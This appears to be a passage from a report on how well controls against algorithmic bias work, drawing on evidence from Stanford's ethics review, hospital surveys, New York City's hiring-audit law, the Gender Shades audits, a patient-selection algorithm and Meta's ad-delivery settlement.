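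Stanford University runs a more powerful board, the Ethics and Society Review. It examines proposals for AI research and requires applicants to explain how they would reduce any harm the work might do to society. According to CASBS, a Stanford research centre that helps to run the process, applicants can't get their funding until they complete the review. In Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024), scholars involved in the review reported that the institute had required it for its research grants for five years.

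Projects must therefore pass the board's review before anyone collects data or writes code, when plans are still easy to change. If the board had reviewed the plan for the hiring model trained on interviewers' ratings, it could have asked whether the ratings measured suitability, and the engineer would not yet have spent months on them.

*ESR* (2021), an early evaluation, surveyed the leaders of 35 projects that the funding programme wanted to support. The questions covered how much the feedback had influenced each project and which parts of the process had helped. Leaders of 23 projects replied, and researchers from 15 projects gave interviews.

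Even favourable answers to such a survey would be limited evidence. Suppose 12 of the 23 respondents said the board had influenced their project. Depending on the 12 who didn't reply, the true number could be from 12 to 24 out of 35 (34% to 69%). An applicant who credits the board with a change might also have made it anyway, and the evaluators had no record of what applicants thought or did about ethics beforehand. They also warn that those who took part may have been more interested in the subject or more favourable to the board.

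The board also reviews research proposals, not products. Reviewers can question a proposal's choice of data or label, but they can't measure a disparity in a system that doesn't exist yet. University researchers depend on the grant, whereas a company's board may depend on the managers whose product it wants to stop. The Stanford review is a good example of how to give a board leverage, but the survey doesn't show whether a company's own board would make its products less biased.

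### How common testing is in hospitals

Surveys can show how widespread a control is, which interviews can't. The data on US hospitals are unusually good because the American Hospital Association surveys them every year about their software. The figures below cover hospitals that use predictive AI, for example to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate.

| Share of hospitals that tested for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
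|---|---|---|
| All or most of their models | 44% | 57% |
| Some or a few of their models | 29% | 17% |
| At least some of their models | 73% | 74% |

Healthcare Dive summarised the 2023 results as showing that less than half of hospitals evaluate their tools for bias. Its 44% figure matches the share that tested all or most of their models. Nearly three-quarters tested at least a few. Both descriptions are fair, but meeting the stricter standard protects patients better, because a hospital that tests two models out of ten may not have tested the one that ranks patients for extra care.

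The growth between 2023 and 2024 came from hospitals testing more of their models, while the share that tested any hardly changed. Testing for accuracy was more common than testing for bias in both years, and reached 82% in 2024. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, yet 21% of hospitals didn't know whether they had tested for bias. Only about half of hospitals replied, and those with better procedures may have been more likely to reply. The published figures are adjusted for features such as size and location, but can't be adjusted for any such difference in procedures.

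In 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force to evaluate it, and 55% had a designated senior executive, a role resembling the steward that Obermeyer and colleagues recommend. But 74% named more than one responsible body, and a quarter named four. This could mean several layers of checking, or it could recreate the problem of many hands, in which no one is clearly responsible.

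Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals were more likely to test models for accuracy and bias on their own patients if they had high profit margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. Poor hospitals that buy their software often do not run these tests. In-house developers may bring the skill that testing requires, in which case judgement and controls tend to occur together, but the hospitals that build their own models may also simply be richer.

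Outside suppliers matter even more for newer tools. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it in 2025, 85% had tools from third-party developers and only 29% had developed their own. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. To check such a tool for bias, a hospital would have to test, for example, whether the notes contain more mistakes for patients with strong accents, because the tool has no selection rate to compare between groups.

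The figures on bias testing don't cover those tools, and they provide little information about the quality of the tests. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the 2024 survey asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated for bias using local data. A thorough audit, a quick comparison of averages, and an accuracy check that misses label choice bias would all count.

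## Bias audits required by law in New York City

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use automated hiring tools have had to publish the results of their bias audits, whereas a hospital in the hospital survey could report that it had tested its models for bias without showing anyone the results. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems, and researchers have closely followed how employers and auditors responded.

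### What an employer has to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or rank people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. An employer has to take four steps:

1. Decide whether the law covers the tool. It does if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.
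2. Get an independent auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer can't use the tool if its latest audit is more than a year old.
3. Publish a summary on the jobs pages of its website, with the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown.
4. Tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

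The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool's vendor. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of passing or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large disparity, because few employers interview half of the people who apply. In the earlier example, women's scores form the same bell curve as men's but are a quarter of a standard deviation lower. With equal numbers of each, about 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only people whose scores would put them in the top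 5% of men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.58.

The law gives employers a lot of discretion. Coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool, so two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many companies if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The notice to candidates must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

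Local Law 144 does not require anyone to fix a tool, whatever the audit result. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms this in its questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, compared with 25% of Asian women, an impact ratio of 0.33. The groups are tiny (16 men and 12 women), but an employer with this result could publish it and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

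### 391 employers and 18 reports

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits in the autumn of 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. They searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

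Some of the 95% of employers for which the students found no report may have been acting legally. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't influential enough for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. It may also have posted its report where the students didn't find it. Only some of these would be violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell how many employers are violating the law.

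The compliance rate therefore depends heavily on how many employers the law covered. It was 100% if the law applied only to the 14 New York employers that posted audit reports, but only about 10% if it applied to half of the 267. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, but their answers didn't settle how many it covered.

The sample consists largely of employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, where the students were enrolled, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The researchers drew it from a list that included employers whose reports they had already found, which probably raised the count of audits. But the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send by email.

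### Missing bad news

Of the 18 reports, 13 were distinct, and these contained 386 impact ratios. Nine of the ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. That is surprisingly few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule.

Employers may be publishing mainly their good results. Suppose half of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish 20% of the good audits and 2% of the bad ones. The public would see ten good audits and one bad one, and might think 91% of tools pass. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but several auditors told the companion study's researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, for reasons unknown outside the company.

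Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine of at most $547,500 a year, by Wright and colleagues' calculation, and only if someone notices.

The federal government has since become less of a threat to such employers. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against unequal effects. But JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes state-level changes under which an employer can be liable for a tool's discriminatory impact unless it shows that the tool is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory practice would do. Employers in New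 York therefore still have good reason not to disclose a bad audit result.

### What the auditors saw

For the companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but thought the law worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which is always awful but has to come before the better ones.

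Several blamed the loose definition of which tools count. In public comments on the city's draft rules, campaign groups had warned that employers would declare themselves exempt by claiming that no tool they used "substantially assists" a decision. Industry wanted to keep that test, and the city kept it.

Auditors also struggled to get data. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and can refuse to share them, sometimes citing a non-disclosure agreement. Even when auditors got the data, the rules gave little guidance on which records to use. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. Some auditors said that others in the business still guessed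 applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids.

Auditors disagreed about whether they should help to fix what an audit finds. Some advised clients on reducing bias, and others thought that this would compromise their independence. Thompson saw the same tension in his proposal for overseers. The law favours independence, at least on paper, so nobody has the job of fixing the problems an audit finds.

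The interviews contain some evidence that audits change how organisations behave. One auditor said clients who had been "frugal" with their data gave full access once the early results showed a problem. Another described clients going through denial and despair before accepting that their tool might be biased, and said the audits got staff talking about how their company should use AI. If these accounts are accurate, the audits are a control that helps people to exercise judgement. But auditors sell this kind of advice, and some said it pays better than the audits, so they have a reason to think well of its effects, and their complaints about their own audits are easier to believe.

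### Inside the published reports

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the analysis.

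At least one impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the 2% that Wright and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things. A full audit contains 23 ratios, of which three equal 1 because they belong to the highest-rated groups. If each of the other 20 had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 46% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. The 53% is therefore weak evidence that half of the tools are seriously biased, especially since some of the groups are very small. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

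Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool being audited. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one of these audits took its scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so an audit based on them will usually show little bias, whatever the real tool does.

Pooled data caused a subtler problem. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same calculations. A job seeker who read one of these couldn't tell how much of it described the company she was applying to. Pooling can also cancel out opposite biases, since the rules let auditors combine different kinds of job:

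| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 for women |
| Office jobs | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 for men |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

These numbers are invented, but the risk seems real. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

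The city defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so it can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

### Applicants with no recorded group

The most common gap was missing demographic data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with missing data than without. Auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation and report only how many there were.

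For example, a tool might select 100 of 500 applicants from group A, 85 of 500 from group B, and 20 of another 200 whose group nobody recorded.

| Where the 200 applicants belong | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 100/500 = 20% | 85/500 = 17% | 0.85 |
| All in group B | 100/500 = 20% | 105/700 = 15% | 0.75 |
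| Half in each, selected at the same rate | 110/600 = 18.3% | 95/600 = 15.8% | 0.86 |
| All in group A | 120/700 = 17.1% | 85/500 = 17% | 0.99 |

The published ratio of 0.85 is consistent with a tool that fails the four-fifths rule and with one that treats the groups almost identically.

Outsiders know even less than this table assumes, because the law doesn't require an audit to state how many of the unrecorded applicants the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues therefore worked out the extremes for each group, supposing that all the unrecorded applicants belonged to it and that the tool had selected none of them or every one:

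lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unrecorded)

highest rate = (selected + unrecorded) / (applicants + unrecorded)

Group B's lowest possible rate is 85/700, or 12.1%, and its highest is 285/700, or 40.7%. Dividing these by group A's 20% gives impact ratios from 0.61 to 2.04, a range too wide to be useful. By the same calculation, 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8.

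That figure is a worst case, because missing applicants rarely all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Both figures measure the share of published ratios that could mislead a reader who took them at face value, not the share of tools that are biased.

The ban on guessing people's race or sex prevents some errors, but it also stops auditors from filling in missing data. As a simple improvement, Gerchick and colleagues recommend also publishing selection rates for applicants whose race or sex was not recorded. In the example, the tool selected 10% of these applicants, compared with 18.5% of everyone else. An auditor who saw those figures ought to ask who these applicants were and why the tool selected so few of them.

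### Two years of weak enforcement

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This was unlikely to work, because applicants who never receive a notice usually don't know that a tool assessed them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems when they reviewed the same companies. DCWP hadn't consulted the city's technology office, although, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating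 AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), it had acknowledged that its technical expertise was limited.

No court has confirmed the 17 potential violations, but differences of opinion don't easily explain the gap between one and 17. The findings also slightly reduce the uncertainty about null compliance. These companies had published something, so at least some employers that accept that the law covers them probably still don't follow it properly.

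DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In 2026 it also gained a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November. The extra money and staff are real changes, though law firms have a commercial interest in telling clients to expect trouble. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

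The law's duties seem to have stayed the same. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation still described it as requiring a yearly independent audit, a published summary and notice to candidates. The city's page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentions no amendment.

### A failed control or an unenforced one?

Poor enforcement explains much of what went wrong, but not all of it. If DCWP inspected every employer in the city, more audits would appear and fewer would rest on random numbers. But the audits would still measure scoring tools at the median, combine different jobs and leave out applicants with no recorded group. The law would still not require an employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 to do anything about it.

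The law is designed to reach only the first step on the ladder of outcomes, where someone notices a possible bias. Its supporters hoped that publicity would lead to the later steps, because applicants would avoid biased employers and vendors would improve their tools to keep customers. That required applicants to find and understand the audits. In the study by Wright and colleagues, students trained to search for them often found nothing after clicking through 17 or more pages. An applicant who found an impact ratio of 0.7 would still have to guess whether the company's human recruiters were any fairer.

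The New York evidence therefore counts heavily against one design, in which the employer decides whether the control applies and can ignore the result. It has much less bearing on an audit inside a company where a senior manager can suspend a tool that fails. It also doesn't favour relying on individual judgement, because nobody compared the audited tools with similar tools whose developers were trusted to look for bias themselves. The law left conscientious employers free to do more than it required, but few seem to have done so publicly.

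Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the score, and would set a minimum impact ratio. Removing the employer's discretion over coverage seems more valuable, because the city could then identify which employers are missing audits. A minimum ratio would give the audit some force, but it would also increase the incentive to cherry-pick, so it would need strict rules about data.

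No study has measured whether the law reduced bias. Gerchick and colleagues came closest. They had 25 reports from the first year and could compare 2023 with 2024 for 13 of them. They couldn't interpret the changes in the ratios, because some of the later audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, others mixed old data with new, and nothing in the reports showed whether the vendor had altered the tool in between. A useful comparison would need the tool's version number, the same kinds of job, and separate data for each year. It would also need a comparison group of employers not covered by the law, which are hard to find when vendors sell the same software across the country.

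One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs to comply with the law. That removes algorithmic bias by definition, but applicants benefit only if the people who took over the decisions discriminate less than the software did.

### Legal duties elsewhere

Other governments have chosen different mixtures of testing, disclosure and liability. Colorado has had a law against bias in insurers' algorithms since November 2023, but Groves and colleagues note that it doesn't require independent audits. In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, whether or not the employer has tested the tool. Employers there must also tell staff when they use AI for these purposes, though as of June 2026 the state had postponed its detailed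 rules on notices. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows New York's notice requirement but not its audit. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so a careful audit could help an employer's defence as well as supply evidence against it.

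## Deployed products measured before and after a fix

Researchers have measured bias before and after a fix in a few deployed products, though comparable measurements are lacking for New York's hiring tools. The best-known cases involve face-analysis software, an algorithm that selects patients for extra care, and Meta's system for delivering adverts. In all three, outsiders found a bias, and researchers later measured the effect of changing the software.

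### Face-analysis software

In 2016 Joy Buolamwini, then a master's student at MIT, began studying face-analysis software after she had trouble with face detection systems herself (Algorithmic Justice League, *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*). In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Each product guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Other developers build these products into their own apps, so a fault in one product can affect many users.

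The test used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the pictures, compared with only 4.4% in a US government test set from 2015. On a test set like that, a product could misclassify a third of the darker-skinned women and lose only 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, so a developer who checked overall accuracy alone could easily miss the problem.

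All three products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. To check whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments explained this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women there and made no mistakes on the other groups.

They sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018, naming the companies. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

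| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | The same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | Not measured | 22.5 points |
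| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | Not measured | 31.4 points |

The improvements are too large to be due to chance. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 35% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the rates for this group fell by 18 to 30 points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed close to zero.

It is harder to tell whether the audit caused the improvement. Face-analysis software was getting better generally, and Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group because their 2017 figures are missing. Still, a uniform industry trend is an unlikely explanation. If Amazon's error rate had also fallen by 18 to 30 points, it would have started between 49% and 62%, about as bad as random guessing or worse. Kairos would have started between 40% and 53%, and products that inaccurate would have been hard to sell.

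However, the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Kairos had therefore been exposed to the publicity, and it still had a high error rate.

IBM's timing also casts doubt on the theory that publicity prompted the fix. IBM released its new version after 66 days, early enough for Buolamwini to present the updated results when she launched the study, so it must have started work before most of the press coverage. The private warning may have been enough, because IBM knew that publicity would follow, or its engineers may already have been working on a new version.

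IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which suggests that the audit at least influenced their priorities. Both also emphasised better training data, in line with the results of the engineers' trial. Microsoft set up an ethics committee in March 2018, after the study came out, so some of its organisational controls came after the outside pressure.

The audit was not fully independent. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, and Buolamwini co-wrote the study of whether her audit had worked. But the error rates come from simple counts, and the researchers did not share the test pictures with any company between the two audits.

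Nobody seems to have tested these products in the same way in 2025 or 2026. IBM's can no longer be tested, because IBM left the face recognition market in 2020. Attention has moved to software that creates faces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measures gender and skin-tone bias in two image generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, and cites the follow-up audit as evidence that public testing can lead companies to act. A later test of the same generators could show whether public testing has that effect again.

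### An algorithm that selects patients for extra care

The face products were designed to predict the right thing but did so badly for some people. The models that health systems used to find patients with complex needs were accurate, but they predicted health costs instead of need.

An invented example shows how this produces bias. Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,500 a year to a white patient's costs but only $2,000 to a Black patient's, because the Black patient has more trouble getting care. If the programme admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000, a white patient needs four illnesses to qualify and a Black patient needs five. Obermeyer and colleagues mention poor insurance and a lack of transport to hospital as causes of the real gap in costs, along with evidence that doctors recommend less treatment for Black patients. The bias arose even though the algorithm did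 not use race as an input.

The researchers found the bias by comparing patients with the same score. Over the following year, the Black patients had more flare-ups of chronic conditions than the white patients. Most laboratory results, such as blood sugar and blood pressure, showed the same pattern. These measures are imperfect too, since a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnosis or test results, but they depend less on access to care than costs do.

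The original study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, appeared in *Science* in 2019. Before publication, its researchers approached the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same data and training process but changed the target from cost to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

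The comparison used the same patients and changed only the target, so neither general progress nor a different mix of patients can explain the result. But it was a simulation on past records and did not change any patient's care.

A second figure from the study is also hypothetical. The researchers calculated that removing the bias at one hospital would raise Black patients' share of those automatically selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They reached this figure by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, without installing a new algorithm.

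The researchers hoped that the manufacturer would build the improvement into a later version. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of such a version in use. The benefit to patients could well be smaller than 84%, because a patient whom the new algorithm selects must still enrol in the programme and attend appointments. A lack of transport that kept her costs low before can also prevent her from doing so.

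This case therefore reaches only the "changed model" step on the ladder of outcomes, but it shows that a company's staff can remove most of a large bias cheaply once somebody identifies the cause. They already had the data they needed, but none of them had asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

### Meta's adverts for housing

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram choose who is eligible to see an advert, but Meta's software selects which of those people see it. An advert for a flat can therefore reach mostly white users even if the landlord aimed it at everyone. Journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics documented such patterns before the US housing department investigated. The department referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued Meta in June 2022.

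Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, it paid $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed. That sum is trivial for Meta, but the company also made a more demanding promise to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) and meet numerical targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026.

"Variance" has a special meaning here. It compares each group's share of the eligible audience with its share of the advert's impressions, where an impression is one showing of the advert to one person:

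variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − share of impressions|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Users report their own sex, but Meta doesn't record their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

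VRS works by changing bids. Whenever Meta can show someone an advert, it holds an automatic auction between adverts, which it ranks by a formula:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality score

Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.12, so it loses to a rival with 0.15. If the advert has reached too few men, VRS might raise the bid to 3 for a user who would help correct this. The total becomes 0.17, and the advert wins. VRS keeps measuring the audience and raising or lowering bids as the advert runs. It has learned from past data which adjustments tend to reduce the variance, and it does not receive an individual user's sex or race.

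The targets set how many housing adverts must stay within a given variance, and they became stricter during 2023. Guidehouse's first report as outside reviewer was *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and its fifth was *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The figures below cover adverts with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Share of housing adverts with a variance of | Target for April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
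|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less by estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less by estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but these figures can't show how much VRS achieved, because it was already running in the first period. The two periods are also not quite comparable, because in 2023 the calculations included only adverts that started and finished within the period, whereas from 2024 Meta planned to include any advert that finished within it.

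The reviewer's independence is limited too. Meta proposed Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly in both reports, which is unsurprising because it calculated them from totals Meta supplied. It could check the arithmetic but not whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly. Guidehouse did find one possible distortion, mostly to Meta's disadvantage, from the random noise Meta adds to its race estimates to protect privacy. In a test on artificial data, the noise cut the share of adverts within the 5% limit from 54% to 33%.

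### Testing Meta's system from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, supplied the missing comparison by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, each on a budget of $20 for 24 hours. They labelled only one advert in each pair as housing, which switches VRS on. The adverts were for other things, such as golf, insurance and a hair product aimed at Black women, because Meta might have rejected an unlabelled housing advert.

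Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests that measured it. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was under 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without VRS, so there was less to correct. The two adverts in a pair differed only in whether VRS was used and in their audiences, which were separate and randomly drawn, so general improvements to Meta's software can't explain the result.

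One part of the method biases the results in favour of VRS. Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts with VRS. Those adverts were bound to look close to their own average. The raw figures avoid this problem. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair-product advert without VRS and 43–44% with it. The consistency of the figures with VRS suggests that it was steering towards a fixed target.

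Meta also applies VRS voluntarily to adverts for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as one of these, 55–60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result without VRS. Meta was using the same technology but had no legal duty to reach a particular result. This is unusually direct evidence that the binding target mattered, though it comes from one advert shown to three audiences.

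On average, adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. In four of the six comparisons for the hair-product advert, both groups saw it less often. Reducing a disparity in this way makes treatment more equal without giving either group a better chance of seeing the advert.

Imana and colleagues found that another method, which splits an advert's budget, reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. The settlement limited how much disparity Meta could leave, but Meta's engineers chose how to reduce it, and their choice substantially affected users and advertisers.

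### Tuning to the audited metric

A company that knows how outsiders will measure its product can improve the measurement without improving the product much. Meta's settlement leaves ample scope for this because it counts impressions rather than people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half of the impressions. The variance is therefore zero, although 100 times as many men as women saw the advert. Upturn (2025), a US group that works on technology and civil rights, makes the same criticism.

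The targets also give small and large adverts equal weight. Meta is allowed to leave 19% of adverts above the 10% limit for race. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that if these were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta does this, but nobody could tell from the reviewer's published figures if it did. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for large and small adverts, and measuring how many people in each group see an advert.

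IBM's results in face analysis depended heavily on which guesses it counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the *Gender Shades* test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the guesses in which its software was more than 99% confident. That might be reasonable for a customer who ignores all other guesses, but it hides most of the errors from a customer who uses them. The discrepancy is also a good reason to have the same outside party measure a product before and after a fix.

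Keeping the test pictures private made it harder for companies to train on them, but *Gender Shades* described the pictures well enough for a company to build a similar set. Software tuned to portraits of politicians might still fail on badly lit snapshots, or at a different task such as checking whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of which do that task. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A company can therefore fix its gender classifier and still sell police a product that is more likely to misidentify Black people than white people.

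A narrow audit gives engineers a specific fault to repair. A vague finding that face software treats people unfairly would have been easier to ignore. But attempts to satisfy an audit can also do harm. Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warn in *Saving Face* that auditing can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more diverse dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

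### Who deserves the credit

| Case | Who noticed the bias | Who could change the product | Main pressure on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | A master's student, and later her co-author | Microsoft, IBM and Megvii | Public comparison with competitors |
| Patient selection | University researchers with access to medical records | The manufacturer, and the health systems that bought the algorithm | A forthcoming article in a leading journal |
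| Housing adverts | Journalists, civil-rights groups and academics, followed by the government | Meta | A lawsuit, court oversight and numerical targets |

All three repairs started with the individual judgement of people who had not built the products. Buolamwini noticed a problem because the software failed on her own face, and nobody required her to investigate it. The companies' engineers evidently had the skill to make large improvements within months. Before the audits, they either didn't know about the bias or had other priorities, and the public record doesn't show which.

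A bias becomes a famous case only if the people who built the product missed it or left it in place. If an engineer finds and fixes one before release, journalists and academics have nothing to discover. These cases can therefore show what works after practitioners have failed to prevent bias, but not how often practitioners prevent it.

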